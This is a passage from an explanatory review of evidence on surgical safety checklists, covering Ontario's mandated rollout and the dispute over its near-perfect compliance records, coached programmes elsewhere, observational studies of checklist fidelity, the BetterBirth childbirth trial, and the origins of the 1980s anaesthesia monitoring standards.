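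Ontario's low-risk patients do not fully explain the difference either. About 61% of the operations were on patients who went home the same day, and a fifth were eye surgery, which means many patients had almost no risk of dying even without a checklist. But among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, higher than the starting rate in the eight-hospital study, and it fell only to 1.58%. Among emergency patients it fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. These relative falls of about 8% and 9% were similar to the overall figure, and neither was statistically significant.

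The hospital-by-hospital results also show how published studies could mislead. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. If the checklist had no effect anywhere, chance would put two or three of the 101 hospitals in each group. Any of the six could have published an honest before-and-after study reporting that the checklist worked, and the three would probably have been less eager to publish.

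### The dispute over what went wrong

Ontario's hospitals recorded 92% compliance with the checklist rule from April to June 2010 and at least 98% after that. In each hospital a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed the checklist.

Leape did not believe these figures. His editorial accompanying the study, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), names Ontario among several governments that had mandated or strongly encouraged the checklist. Leape argues that "gaming is universal", in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* If a hospital requires a checklist, he says, whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. On this account, the checklist failed in Ontario because teams did not really use it.

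Leape also thought the mandate was premature, because most hospitals were still struggling to introduce the checklist and a rule would mainly produce records. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes the editorial's claim that "regulation works best when a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm". In the PSNet interview, Leape proposes instead that groups of hospitals learn together, on the model of Keystone, which would cost perhaps $10 million for a single state to introduce this one practice.

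Observers in other countries had seen teams skip much of the checklist while their hospitals reported using it. But nobody systematically watched Ontario's teams, so the low fidelity there is an inference, drawn partly from the disappointing result itself. Leape told PSNet that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists, and that his first thought on reading the study was that something must be wrong with it. If supporters treat every failure as proof that people did not use the checklist properly, no result can count against the checklist. To avoid that, researchers have to measure fidelity before they know the outcome.

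Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. A physician writing on KevinMD (2014) used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Drug trials normally count everyone assigned to the drug, including those who stop taking it, because a drug that patients will not take does them little good. To the physician, blaming the users rather than the checklist is therefore "a distinction without a difference".

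The two answers are useful for different decisions. Ontario's results are good evidence for a health minister considering a mandate, because they show what happens when a government issues one, including the half-hearted compliance that follows. They give little evidence of what the checklist does when people use it, which is what a head of surgery who is prepared to spend a year getting teams to use it well needs to know.

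Critics also complained that Ontario's three-month measurement period was too short, and Gawande pointed out that deaths in the American veterans' hospitals took three months to begin falling. But Ontario's measurement began three months after each hospital started using the checklist and continued to the end of the sixth month, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. The eight-hospital study, which critics did not reject on these grounds, resumed collecting data in the first week of use. Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists Don’t Always Lead to Improvement* (2014) reports that a Dutch study of SURPASS, a much longer checklist covering the patient's whole stay, also used three-month periods. Deaths in that study fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, with no change in comparison hospitals.

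A study of children's surgery allowed more time for the checklist to take effect. In *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016) compared 14,458 operations in the year to September 2009 with 14,314 in the year to September 2011, well after public reporting began, across 116 hospitals. The complication rate was 4.08% before and 4.12% after, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 and an interval from 0.90 to 1.14. Only one child died in the two years combined, so the study could not show whether the checklist affected deaths. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have little left to prevent where serious complications are already uncommon. They also note that the compliance figures, again above 98%, do not measure how well teams carried out the checks.

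Urbach thought the early studies had promised too much. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues observe that few of their critics considered this possibility. The claimed benefit was larger than the combined benefit of the checklist's parts. Previous research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. North American hospitals had also been marking surgical sites and monitoring oxygen for years, so it was hard to see how reading these steps aloud could save so many lives.

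They also warn against comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams did not. A Dutch hospital found lower mortality only where staff had completed it in full, which looks like strong support for Leape. But teams are most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die anyway, so completed checklists would go with better survival even if they did nothing. (Across all that hospital's patients, deaths fell by 15% after adjustment, which lies within Ontario's interval.)

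Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result, but they do not accept that Ontario introduced the checklist unusually badly. They note that 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme, and the province's approach was consistent with WHO's recommendations. Still, the province required no formal team training, and only nine of the 92 hospitals that supplied their checklist had written a customised one. Ontario's rollout was much closer than the eight-hospital study to how most governments spread the checklist, which is a reason to take its result seriously.

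### Programmes that trained and coached

The largest test of training comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 of its hospitals that had received a team-training programme with 34 that had not yet received it, using data on 182,409 operations from 2006 to 2008.

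Each hospital spent two months preparing and then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Using methods from aviation, staff learned to challenge one another about safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. Hospitals adapted sample checklists to their own needs. For the next year, coaches interviewed the teams by telephone every quarter. The programme began in 2006, before WHO had published its surgical checklist, although Gawande describes it as a programme to implement that checklist.

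Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others, though the smaller fall could be due to chance. The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, at 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals with unusually high death rates tend to move back towards the average anyway, so some of the extra improvement may have happened without training. The decline in the trained group was about two and a half times as large as in the untrained group, but only about one and a half times as large when Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting points.

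Hospitals with more training also had fewer deaths, by about 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter of training. This could be because coaching works or because better-prepared hospitals went first. Regional directors had ranked their preferred dates partly by how ready their hospitals were.

These results do not show that coached hospitals did better than Ontario's, even though one study found a significant effect and the other did not. The coached hospitals' 18% fall is within the range consistent with Ontario's data. Measured against the change in untrained hospitals, the fall is about 12%, close to Ontario's 9%.

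In 2014 Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had shown the checklist to work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, a Norwegian team, published one the following year, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually adopts the procedure, but in a random order. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals took part, and those still waiting to start served as a comparison for those that had started. Matching Michigan also brought in its units in stages, but not in a random order.

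Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Haugen (2020), a later paper from the same group, gives the absolute reduction as 8.4 percentage points (interval 6.3 to 10.5) and reports that the effect was strongest where teams followed the checklist most closely. Patients also went home 0.8 days earlier on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This trial is the best evidence that the checklist itself can prevent harm, because the specialties received it in random order, which makes it much harder to attribute the improvement to a general trend. However, the trial randomised only five specialties, and the teams knew which phase they were in. All the groups received the checklist in much the same way, so the trial cannot show whether it worked because of the coaching or whether a mandate alone would have worked as well.

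Scotland began introducing the checklist in 2008 as part of a national safety programme and, according to Gawande, supported it for several years with local champions in every hospital and continuing monitoring. Ramsay and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, analysed 6.8 million surgical admissions between 2000 and 2014. The death rate fell from 0.76% to 0.46%, and they associate the checklist with a relative reduction of about 37%. The rate had been almost flat beforehand and fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Death rates among patients who had no surgery did not follow the same pattern.

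That comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other measures in the same national programme, some of which also targeted surgical patients. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from about 18% to 55%, and the lower end is again close to the size of effect that the Ontario study could have missed.

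### Hospitals that volunteer

Hospitals in South Carolina could join a voluntary programme with twelve steps for introducing the checklist, and 14 completed it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compares these 14 with the state's other 44 hospitals. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals. It rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others, though that rise could be due to chance.

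Hospitals that volunteer may differ from the rest in ways that affect their patients' survival, such as having more staff, better managers or surgeons who are already interested in safety. If these advantages are stable, researchers can deal with them by checking whether deaths in the two groups followed the same trend beforehand, and in South Carolina they did. A difference that arises at the same time as the programme is harder to deal with. For example, a new head of surgery might sign the hospital up for the checklist programme and also reorganise emergency care. If the reorganisation reduced deaths, the fall would coincide with the programme, and the earlier trend would not show that the checklist was not the cause.

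South Carolina's comparison has a second selection effect, because it compares hospitals that completed all twelve steps with all the others, including any that joined and gave up. A hospital that can finish a long improvement programme is probably good at other things too. The KevinMD essay's standard would require counting every hospital that set out to use the checklist, which would probably make the benefit look smaller. The study shows that a group of willing hospitals improved while the rest of the state did not, but it doesn't show that coaching would have improved the unwilling ones.

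The eight-hospital study has a similar problem. WHO chose the hospitals for geographical variety, but each needed a local investigator to lead the project and managers who would support it. A hospital where the senior surgeons thought the checklist was nonsense could not easily have met those conditions.

Ontario's experience provides a rough check on whether willingness alone is enough. Some of its hospitals started using the checklist as early as June 2008, more than a year before the ministry required it, while 37 started in April 2010, shortly before public reporting. Urbach and colleagues assumed that the early adopters were keener and looked for a larger benefit among them, but did not find one. The date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since an early start may reflect one manager's decision. But if volunteering were the main reason for success, the early adopters should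 have done at least somewhat better.

### Compulsion and support

Ontario's failure and South Carolina's success suggest a simple lesson, that persuasion works and mandates do not. The other programmes do not fit it.

| Programme | Did hospitals have a choice? | Help with introducing it | Deaths, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Yes | Local leader, feedback on weaknesses, visits | 1.5% to 0.8% |
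| Ontario | No, from September 2009 | Left largely to each hospital | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Veterans' hospitals | Over timing only | Joint training day, a year of coaching | 1.7% to 1.4%; untrained hospitals 1.5% to 1.4% |
| South Carolina | Yes | Twelve-step programme | 3.38% to 2.84%; other hospitals 3.50% to 3.71% |
| Scotland | National programme | Local champions, continuing monitoring | 0.76% to 0.46%, from 2000 to 2014 |

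The veterans' programme is the clearest exception. It began with a few volunteers, but in October 2006 a senior official ordered every hospital with a surgical service and an intensive-care unit to take part. Directors could say when they wanted the training but could not refuse it. Deaths fell under the mandate. Unlike Ontario's, the programme closed operating rooms for a day so that everybody could train, and staff then called for a year to ask how the briefings were going.

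Critics of mandates usually compare hospitals that differed both in whether they had a choice and in how much help they received. Voluntary programmes have usually come with help, because hospitals have little reason to join a programme that offers nothing, whereas governments can issue a mandate without paying for any help. Ontario's experience shows that a requirement with public reporting and little organised support can produce records of nearly perfect compliance without a detectable improvement in patients' outcomes. It does not show that the requirement did harm, or that the same hospitals would have done better if the ministry had only recommended the checklist.

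The evidence that support matters is also weaker than its advocates suggest, because none of these studies compared the same checklist with and without coaching in similar hospitals. The closest is a small American study, summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, in which complications occurred in 23.6% of earlier cases, 15.9% of cases after team training alone, and 8.2% of cases in which trained teams also used a checklist. This suggests that training and the checklist each helped, but other changes since the baseline cases could also have contributed.

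If the veterans' programme had followed Leape's advice to wait until a practice is the norm before requiring it, it could not have imposed briefings on hospitals where they were new. A government could test whether coaching is worth its cost by requiring the checklist at every hospital and drawing lots to decide which ones receive coaching first, much as the Norwegian researchers did for the checklist itself. It would also need observers in the operating rooms to measure compliance, rather than relying on hospitals' own reports, which were the source of Ontario's 98% figure.

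## What operating teams did with the checklist

Nobody systematically watched Ontario's teams, but researchers elsewhere have filmed operations, observed them in person or interviewed staff. They generally found that teams did much less of the checklist than was recorded. The causes included duplicated checks, bad timing and senior doctors who took no part.

### Records and observation

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compares video of 45 planned gynaecological operations, all in one operating room in 2021, with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed them completing only 47%.

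The video shows that the teams held the first two pauses in every operation and the last in 80%. On average, about three quarters of the people in the room stopped what they were doing. A hospital that asked only whether a team had used the checklist could therefore have truthfully reported excellent compliance. Ontario's figures were based on a similar yes-or-no judgment.

Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, reported poor adherence at a children's hospital, where most teams checked only 4 of 13 items. They blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist. The size of the problem depends on the standard used. Singer, Molina and Li (2016), in *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance*, found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases. AHRQ (2024), the US government's agency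 for research on healthcare quality, reports a higher figure by a looser standard, with observed teams performing at least 80% of the items in about half of cases.

Paper records are more informative when researchers read them item by item. In January 2010, France's health authority made a 22-item version of the checklist compulsory. That month, Fourcade, Blache and colleagues sampled 80 operations at each of 18 cancer centres for *Barriers to staff adoption of a surgical safety checklist*. On average, 90% of the patients' files contained a checklist, but only 61% contained one with every item ticked. Staff left about 4.5% of all items blank, and nearly half of those blanks were in the final pause. The item they most often left blank, on 12% of forms, was whether the surgeon and anaesthetist had drawn up the postoperative orders together. They almost never left the patient's identity blank.

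A form with blanks may be more accurate than a full one. During 20 hours of observation at two of the centres, Fourcade and colleagues saw staff skip many items but never saw anyone tick an item without checking it. At five centres, though, staff reported that people did tick items they had not checked, sometimes at the end of the day. If a manager demanded full forms, staff could easily tick more items without doing any more checks.

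*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian vascular team that, even after longer experience with the checklist, reported doing more of the time-out than observers saw.

### Senior doctors set the example

England also made the checklist compulsory. *A qualitative evaluation of the barriers and facilitators toward implementation* (Russ, Sevdalis and Moorthy, 2015) examined its introduction through 119 interviews at ten hospitals. Some hospitals planned ahead and introduced it in phases. At others, staff said it had appeared in the operating room one day. The most common barrier was resistance from senior clinicians.

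Health Quality and Safety Commission New Zealand's *Attitudes towards the Surgical Safety Checklist and its Use in New Zealand* (2012), based on interviews with 68 staff at five hospitals, found that operating teams took their cue from the surgeon and, to a lesser extent, from the anaesthetist and senior nurses. If those people felt the checklist undermined their judgment, the whole team used it less rigorously.

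The doctors who felt undermined tended to be older general surgeons and anaesthetists. Orthopaedic, eye, and ear, nose and throat surgeons were often more willing to use the checklist, especially the time-out. Their operations involve a left and a right side or several similar structures, and many had experienced a near miss or could easily imagine one.

Two of the French centres had similar patients, but one completed 84% of its checklists and the other 52%. The head surgeon at the second centre had attended the training but still opposed the checklist, because he thought "administrative tools" were unsuited to his field. His staff called an anaesthetist's measurements of checklist use "boring". More training would probably not have changed his mind, because he already knew what the checklist was for.

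Singer and colleagues also found that teams completed more of the checklist when their surgeons supported it. This is only a correlation. A surgeon may like the checklist because the team already communicates well, in which case winning over a hostile surgeon would raise completion less than the correlation suggests.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in eight Canadian provinces. Seventeen of them worked in Ontario, where hospitals were reporting near-perfect compliance when the interviews took place in 2011. One Ontario surgeon said that nobody went through every item. Another said that nurses were "biased to mark it complete", because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead.

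These interviews give some independent support to Leape's suspicion that Ontario's records were unreliable. Staff gave them three years before the province's disappointing results appeared, so they were not making excuses for those results. David Urbach, who led the outcome study, also wrote the interview study with three others. The interviews show that teams sometimes recorded a checklist they had not completed, but seventeen people are too few to show how often.

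Some of the Canadian doctors who resisted the checklist had a reasonable argument. An anaesthetist in British Columbia said there was little evidence that it made any difference to patients. In 2011 the best-known evidence was the eight-hospital study, which had no control group.

### How a check becomes a tick

Duplication was the most common complaint in France, where 16 of the 18 centres reported it. Staff there already confirmed patients' identities and counted sponges under older procedures, so the checklist seemed to make them record the same work twice. A second check may catch what the first one missed, but not if a nurse just copies the earlier answer.

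Some checks come at a bad moment. The final pause takes place while the anaesthetist is waking the patient, one of the most demanding parts of the job, and persuading them that the pause is valuable would not make them free to take part. In New Zealand the surgeon had often left by then to dictate notes, leaving a trainee to close the wound. In France the tissue samples had sometimes already gone to the laboratory, so nobody could check their labels. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams began the checklist in more than 90% of cases. They performed the time-out best and the final pause worst, at under 50%.

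*The problem with checklists* (Catchpole and Russ, 2015) points out that a surgical team often has no single calm moment when everyone can take part. It compares the surgical checklist with the checklists for an Airbus A319, which average seven tasks, each described in three words or fewer. A pilot can check each task immediately and has nothing to tick or sign. Some items on the surgical checklist need a discussion, which nobody can verify at a glance.

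Hospitals often made nurses responsible for a step that senior doctors could ignore. Canadian nurses did most of the planning for the checklist, with little time and no extra resources, and many lacked the confidence to lead it when surgeons resisted. French nurses said that surgeons and anaesthetists did not always listen when nurses read out the items. The nurses also worried that signing the form would make them legally liable for someone else's mistake.

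When a surgeon will not pause for the checklist, the nurse can try to stop the operation, record the checklist as incomplete and explain why to a manager, or tick the boxes anyway. Ticking the boxes is by far the easiest option. WHO's manual gives the nurse the authority to stop the team, but that authority is of little use without the kind of outside support that Michigan's nurses had.

Audits that count signatures can make this worse. The New Zealand hospitals added spaces for the coordinator's name, signature and the date, none of which WHO's version requires. Most of the hospitals audited the forms, and one sent memos to coordinators who had not complied. Many staff also expected the form to serve as evidence if an operation went wrong. The checklist was meant to make the whole team responsible, but coordinators came to feel personally answerable for the form, while their colleagues felt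 little responsibility for checks outside their own work. The checklist was also a sheet of A4 paper, so only the coordinator could read the items.

Catchpole and Russ add that an audit that counts ticked boxes can penalise a team that skipped some but had a useful conversation about the patient. This objection also applies to the observational studies. A team that completes 47% of the items may still get most of the benefit if the checklist works mainly by getting people to talk, but may lose about half if it works through the individual checks. Nobody has established how much of the checklist a team must complete to protect patients, so these percentages measure how far teams departed from the list rather than how much safety they lost.

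### Experts with their own safeguards

In 2016, about six years after the Norwegian checklist trial, researchers returned to both of its hospitals, watched 12 operations and interviewed 17 staff. Some staff now described recording the checklist as a "tick-off exercise". Anaesthetists and the nurses who worked with them thought the checklist's first pause added nothing, because they had already tested the equipment and assessed the patient's airway, allergies and medicines. The team became silent and attentive minutes after that pause, as the anaesthetic took effect, but not during the pause itself.

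These experts still attended to the risks. The anaesthetic team talked among themselves throughout the operation, as did the surgeon and the nurses, and the anaesthetist spoke directly to the surgeon when necessary. They shared far more information about risk in these small conversations than through the checklist.

But these safeguards mainly protect people who are part of the conversation. Norwegian nurses valued the checklist because they learned the surgical plan from it. The specialists who ran the heart-lung machine said that teams sometimes left them out of the time-out unless they spoke up. An anaesthetist can be right that they learn nothing new from the first pause, even though a nurse in the same room may.

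The checklist had drifted further from its purpose at a teaching hospital in Canada, where the authorities tied compliance to public reporting and to payments for surgery. *The ritualisation of the surgical safety checklist*, by Facey, Baxter and colleagues, describes it as a ceremony of two rituals, one improvised and one scripted. The improvised performances caused disruption, which staff repaired through scripted verification. It was hard to see how any of this made patients safer, and it reproduced the operating room's existing culture instead of changing it. The study covers one hospital and interprets it through a particular sociological theory, but it suggests that people can go on performing a procedure for its own sake after losing sight of what it was for.

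It is unclear how common each of these problems is, because people who agree to an interview are rarely typical. Gagliardi and colleagues invited 607 physicians and interviewed 22, then invited 306 nurses and interviewed 29. In New Zealand the researchers recruited many participants in tea rooms and corridors. People also tend to notice their colleagues' lapses more than their own. The same complaints came up in several countries, so they are unlikely to be local, but fixing what staff complain about will not necessarily improve what they do.

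### What raised fidelity

*Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011) compares five hospitals in Washington State, using interviews with surgeons and the people who led the introduction. Surgical staff supported the checklist and used it thoroughly where leaders explained why the hospital was adopting it and showed staff how to use it. Where leaders did neither, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually abandoned the checklist, despite a hospital-wide mandate. With only five hospitals, other differences between them could explain the pattern. Leaders whose project succeeded may also be more likely to remember having explained it well.

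A children's hospital in Texas had a larger measured improvement. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, according to ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao, Levy and colleagues, 2014) describes the changes. Staff helped rewrite the checklist, and the hospital defined what each item meant and standardised how teams should carry it out. The hospital had originally expected the surgeon to run the checklist but had never specified the surgeon's role. It later gave the job to the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area. Because the hospital made several changes together, it is unclear which one mattered most.

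Some of the Canadian interviewees wanted surgeons rather than nurses to run the checklist. Gillespie and Marshall (2015), who reviewed research on how hospitals sustain surgical checklists, concluded that use lasts better when physicians lead the effort to introduce them. A nurse can still read the items aloud, if the senior surgeon has stopped to answer. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a study in which each profession led the part of the checklist closest to its own work. The share of cases with every item completed rose from 54%, when surgeons had led the whole checklist, to 97%, and the improvement lasted at least 18 months.

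Gillespie and Marshall found that letting staff change the checklist can give them a sense of ownership. It can also fix faults. In France, some staff could not tell whether a "yes" beside "allergies" meant the patient had an allergy or somebody had checked for one. Four months after introducing the form, the health authority added a "not applicable" option to most items. One cancer centre dealt with a gap in communication by requiring the anaesthetist to be present at the end of every operation.

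Staff can also adapt a checklist until it no longer requires them to do anything new. Canadian hospitals often altered theirs to fit existing routines, for example by changing who had to be present or where the checks took place. Some of these changes removed the conversation between professions that the pauses were meant to prompt. Small hospitals tended to drop the introductions, which may be reasonable where everyone has worked together for years. A sensible test for a proposed change is whether it removes a redundant record or lets somebody avoid talking to a colleague.

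### When coaching worked and patients did no better

All these efforts are based on the assumption that patients benefit when staff follow the checklist more closely. The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, tested that assumption with a different WHO checklist, which covers 28 practices around childbirth. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive eight months of coaching. The trial followed 157,145 births.

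The coaches were nurses from outside the facility who visited twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them identify what was preventing its use. Team leaders, who were physicians or public-health specialists, worked with the facility's managers. The average facility received 42 of its 43 planned visits, so too little coaching would not explain a failure of the programme. The programme provided no clinical training, money or medical supplies.

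Independent observers watched births at 15 of the pairs two months after the programme began and again at 12 months, when coaching had been over for four months.

| What observers saw | Month 2 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 18 measured practices performed, coached facilities | 73% | 62% |
| Same measure, uncoached facilities | 42% | 44% |
| Checklist used at admission, coached facilities | 57% | 17% |
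| Checklist used within an hour of birth, coached facilities | 74% | 35% |
| Oxytocin given soon after delivery to prevent bleeding, coached facilities | 80% | 54% |

The coached facilities' lead shrank from 31 percentage points to 18. There were only two observation periods, so it is impossible to tell whether staff performance began to decline when the coaches left or earlier, as visits became less frequent. Use of the checklist fell much further than adherence to the practices on it, so many birth attendants evidently kept following some of the practices after they stopped using the checklist. An audit that counted checklists at month 12 would have exaggerated the decline in care.

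Mothers and babies did no better in the coached facilities. The main outcome combined stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby within seven days, and severe complications reported by the mother. It occurred in 15.1% of births at coached facilities and 15.3% at the others, a risk ratio of 0.99 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.18. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 15% reduction, which the interval narrowly includes. But none of the secondary outcomes, which included deaths of mothers and of newborns, differed significantly. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that more frequent coaching in the trial was associated with higher adherence but not with better health.

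A later analysis seems more encouraging. Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, examined 3,274 of the observed births from both groups of facilities. Each additional practice that staff performed went with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week. If the practices caused that difference, the trial should have found a dramatic effect. Even at month 12, an 18-point lead on 18 practices meant about 3.2 more practices per birth, which would have reduced the odds of death to

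$$0.78^{3.2} \approx 0.45$$

of their level in the uncoached facilities. The trial found nothing like this, so most of the association must have another explanation. Better-run facilities probably perform more of the practices and also keep more babies alive for other reasons. In some cases the cause runs backwards. Babies whom staff did not weigh were three times as likely to die as those they did, because staff generally do not weigh a baby who has died.

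Semrau and colleagues maintain that the practices are useful, since each has its own supporting evidence. They suggest adherence may still have been too low where it mattered. Even with coaching, birth attendants cleaned their hands properly in only 35% of births. Staff may also have behaved better while observers were present, although the trial's results were similar at facilities with and without observers. Other possible reasons were beyond the coaches' control, including poor supplies, limited clinical skills, mothers' underlying health and weak care at the hospitals that received emergencies.

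The birth attendants were mostly nurses and midwives, often with only one or two on a shift, so the trial offers little evidence on how to persuade sceptical specialists. It is more useful for showing what has to happen after a check. Coached staff more often measured mothers' blood pressure, which can reveal a condition that causes fatal seizures. Magnesium sulphate prevents those seizures, but staff did not give it more often. Observers saw them use it in only 7 of the 3,274 births. Measuring blood pressure could not save a woman's life unless somebody recognised a dangerous reading, had the drug to hand and knew how to give it.

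## Anaesthesia monitoring: rules a profession wrote for itself

In 1985, more than twenty years before WHO published its surgical checklist, anaesthetists at Harvard Medical School's nine teaching hospitals wrote compulsory safety rules for themselves. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the specialty's national body, adopted a similar set in October 1986. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that virtually all American anaesthetists came to follow the national rules, although the evidence of benefit was speculative when the ASA introduced them.

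The rules concern how closely someone watches an anaesthetised patient, who often depends on a machine to breathe. If the breathing tube comes loose, or sits in the gullet instead of the windpipe, lack of oxygen can cause brain damage or death within minutes.

### What the rules required

Into the 1980s, some anaesthetists left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment. John Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, writes in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that anaesthetists glanced around the room and wrote down the vital signs every five minutes or so, and that some then went back to a crossword.

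The Harvard standards required continuous attention instead. The table combines the text printed in Gravenstein's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring* (1986) with Thomas Hornbein's 1987 summary of the committee's work.

| What the anaesthetist had to monitor | How |
|---|---|
| The patient, in person | Stay present throughout the anaesthetic |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | Measure at least every five minutes |
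| Heart rhythm | Display the electrocardiogram continuously |
| Breathing, continuously | Any one of several methods, such as watching the breathing bag, listening to breath sounds or measuring exhaled carbon dioxide |
| Circulation, continuously | Any one of several methods, such as feeling the pulse, listening to the heart or displaying arterial pressure |
| Ventilator connections | Use an alarm that sounds if a part comes loose |
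| Oxygen supply | Use an analyser with a low-oxygen alarm |
| Temperature | Keep a means of measuring it at hand |

An anaesthetist could meet the two central requirements, on breathing and circulation, with hands, eyes and ears. Some rules also made exceptions when they were clinically impractical, which answered the complaint that a rule can't foresee every patient.

The committee deliberately kept the rules easy. Jeffrey Cooper, a biomedical engineer who served on it, recalls in PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership* that it mostly chose things anaesthetists already did, so that they would accept the principle of compulsory rules. The committee almost split over leaving out the pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on the finger that continuously estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It did so because members expected some influential older colleagues to resist a device they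 felt they didn't need.

The ASA at first only "encouraged" oximetry and capnography (the measurement of carbon dioxide in exhaled breath). *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) gives the reasons as cost, supply and doubts about whether the instruments worked consistently. The ASA made oximetry compulsory in 1989.

### The objections

Ellison Pierce, the ASA's president in 1984, writes in *ASA Monitoring Guidelines* (2002) that most anaesthetists had long opposed monitoring standards. Many doctors resented being told what to do and assumed that written standards would help patients' lawyers. The legal worry was reasonable, because Harvard's committee called its rules standards rather than guidelines so that anyone who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient could expect to lose in court. Pierce says the standards did not become a weapon for plaintiffs.

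Another objection was the lack of evidence that the rules helped patients. Gravenstein, writing for a foundation that promoted anaesthesia safety, admitted that readers would find no scientific proof that any particular set of rules helped the average patient. Critics disputed even simple monitors. A stethoscope on the chest lets the anaesthetist hear the heart and lungs throughout an operation, but critics liked to tell of colleagues who failed to notice when someone secretly clamped the stethoscope's tube.

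*PACU Oximeters Criticized* (Priano, 1990), a letter from an anaesthetist in Oregon, argues against compulsory oximetry. Priano thought the device would hide incompetence and teach trainees to trust a number instead of examining the patient. Equipping a 15-bed recovery room would cost $75,000 to $100,000, for a benefit nobody had demonstrated. The letter also quotes the anaesthetist Arthur Keats, who pointed out that once a monitor is compulsory, there can be no control group to test whether it works.

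The Harvard rules nevertheless met little opposition. The committee expected resistance but saw none, according to its own paper, *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). Eichhorn (2024), in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology*, says that the hospitals adopted the standards "after some convincing". The rules' modest content probably explains much of this acceptance, since people easily accept a rule they already follow.

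The rules required more change from anaesthetists who had not already been following them, and some of these anaesthetists ignored them. Almost a year after the ASA vote, Pierce (1987) complained in *Good News and Bad News on Safety* that some anaesthetists used no monitoring instruments and frequently left ventilated patients unattended. These accounts come mostly from the people who led the change, and none includes systematic observation of operating rooms, so it is unknown how closely anaesthetists followed the standards at first.

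### What moved the profession

Insurance made the problem urgent. By the early 1980s, anaesthetists in many parts of the United States paid two to three times the average doctor's malpractice premium. In April 1982 a national television programme, *The Deep Sleep*, warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia, and for months afterwards patients came to the operating room with questions. At Harvard, anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. The hospitals' own insurer, CRICO, asked the heads of anaesthesia to prevent the injuries that led to claims, and they responded by setting up the committee.

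Financial pressure led to the committee's creation. Its members chose monitoring because they had studied Harvard's anaesthesia claims from 1976 to 1984 and found that most of the catastrophes involved breathing problems that nobody had recognised in time.

Cooper's earlier research had laid the groundwork by collecting "critical incidents", errors and equipment failures that harmed a patient or could have done. AHRQ PSNet's *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (2015) summarises a 1984 study in which 139 anaesthetists, trainees and nurse-anaesthetists described more than 1,000 incidents. Human error played the dominant role. Such incidents are common enough to reveal patterns that rare catastrophes cannot. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* credits the work with giving clinicians insights they could act on. But the work only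 partly supported closer watching. According to APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*, in at least a third of the incidents the anaesthetist had been paying adequate attention and made some other mental error.

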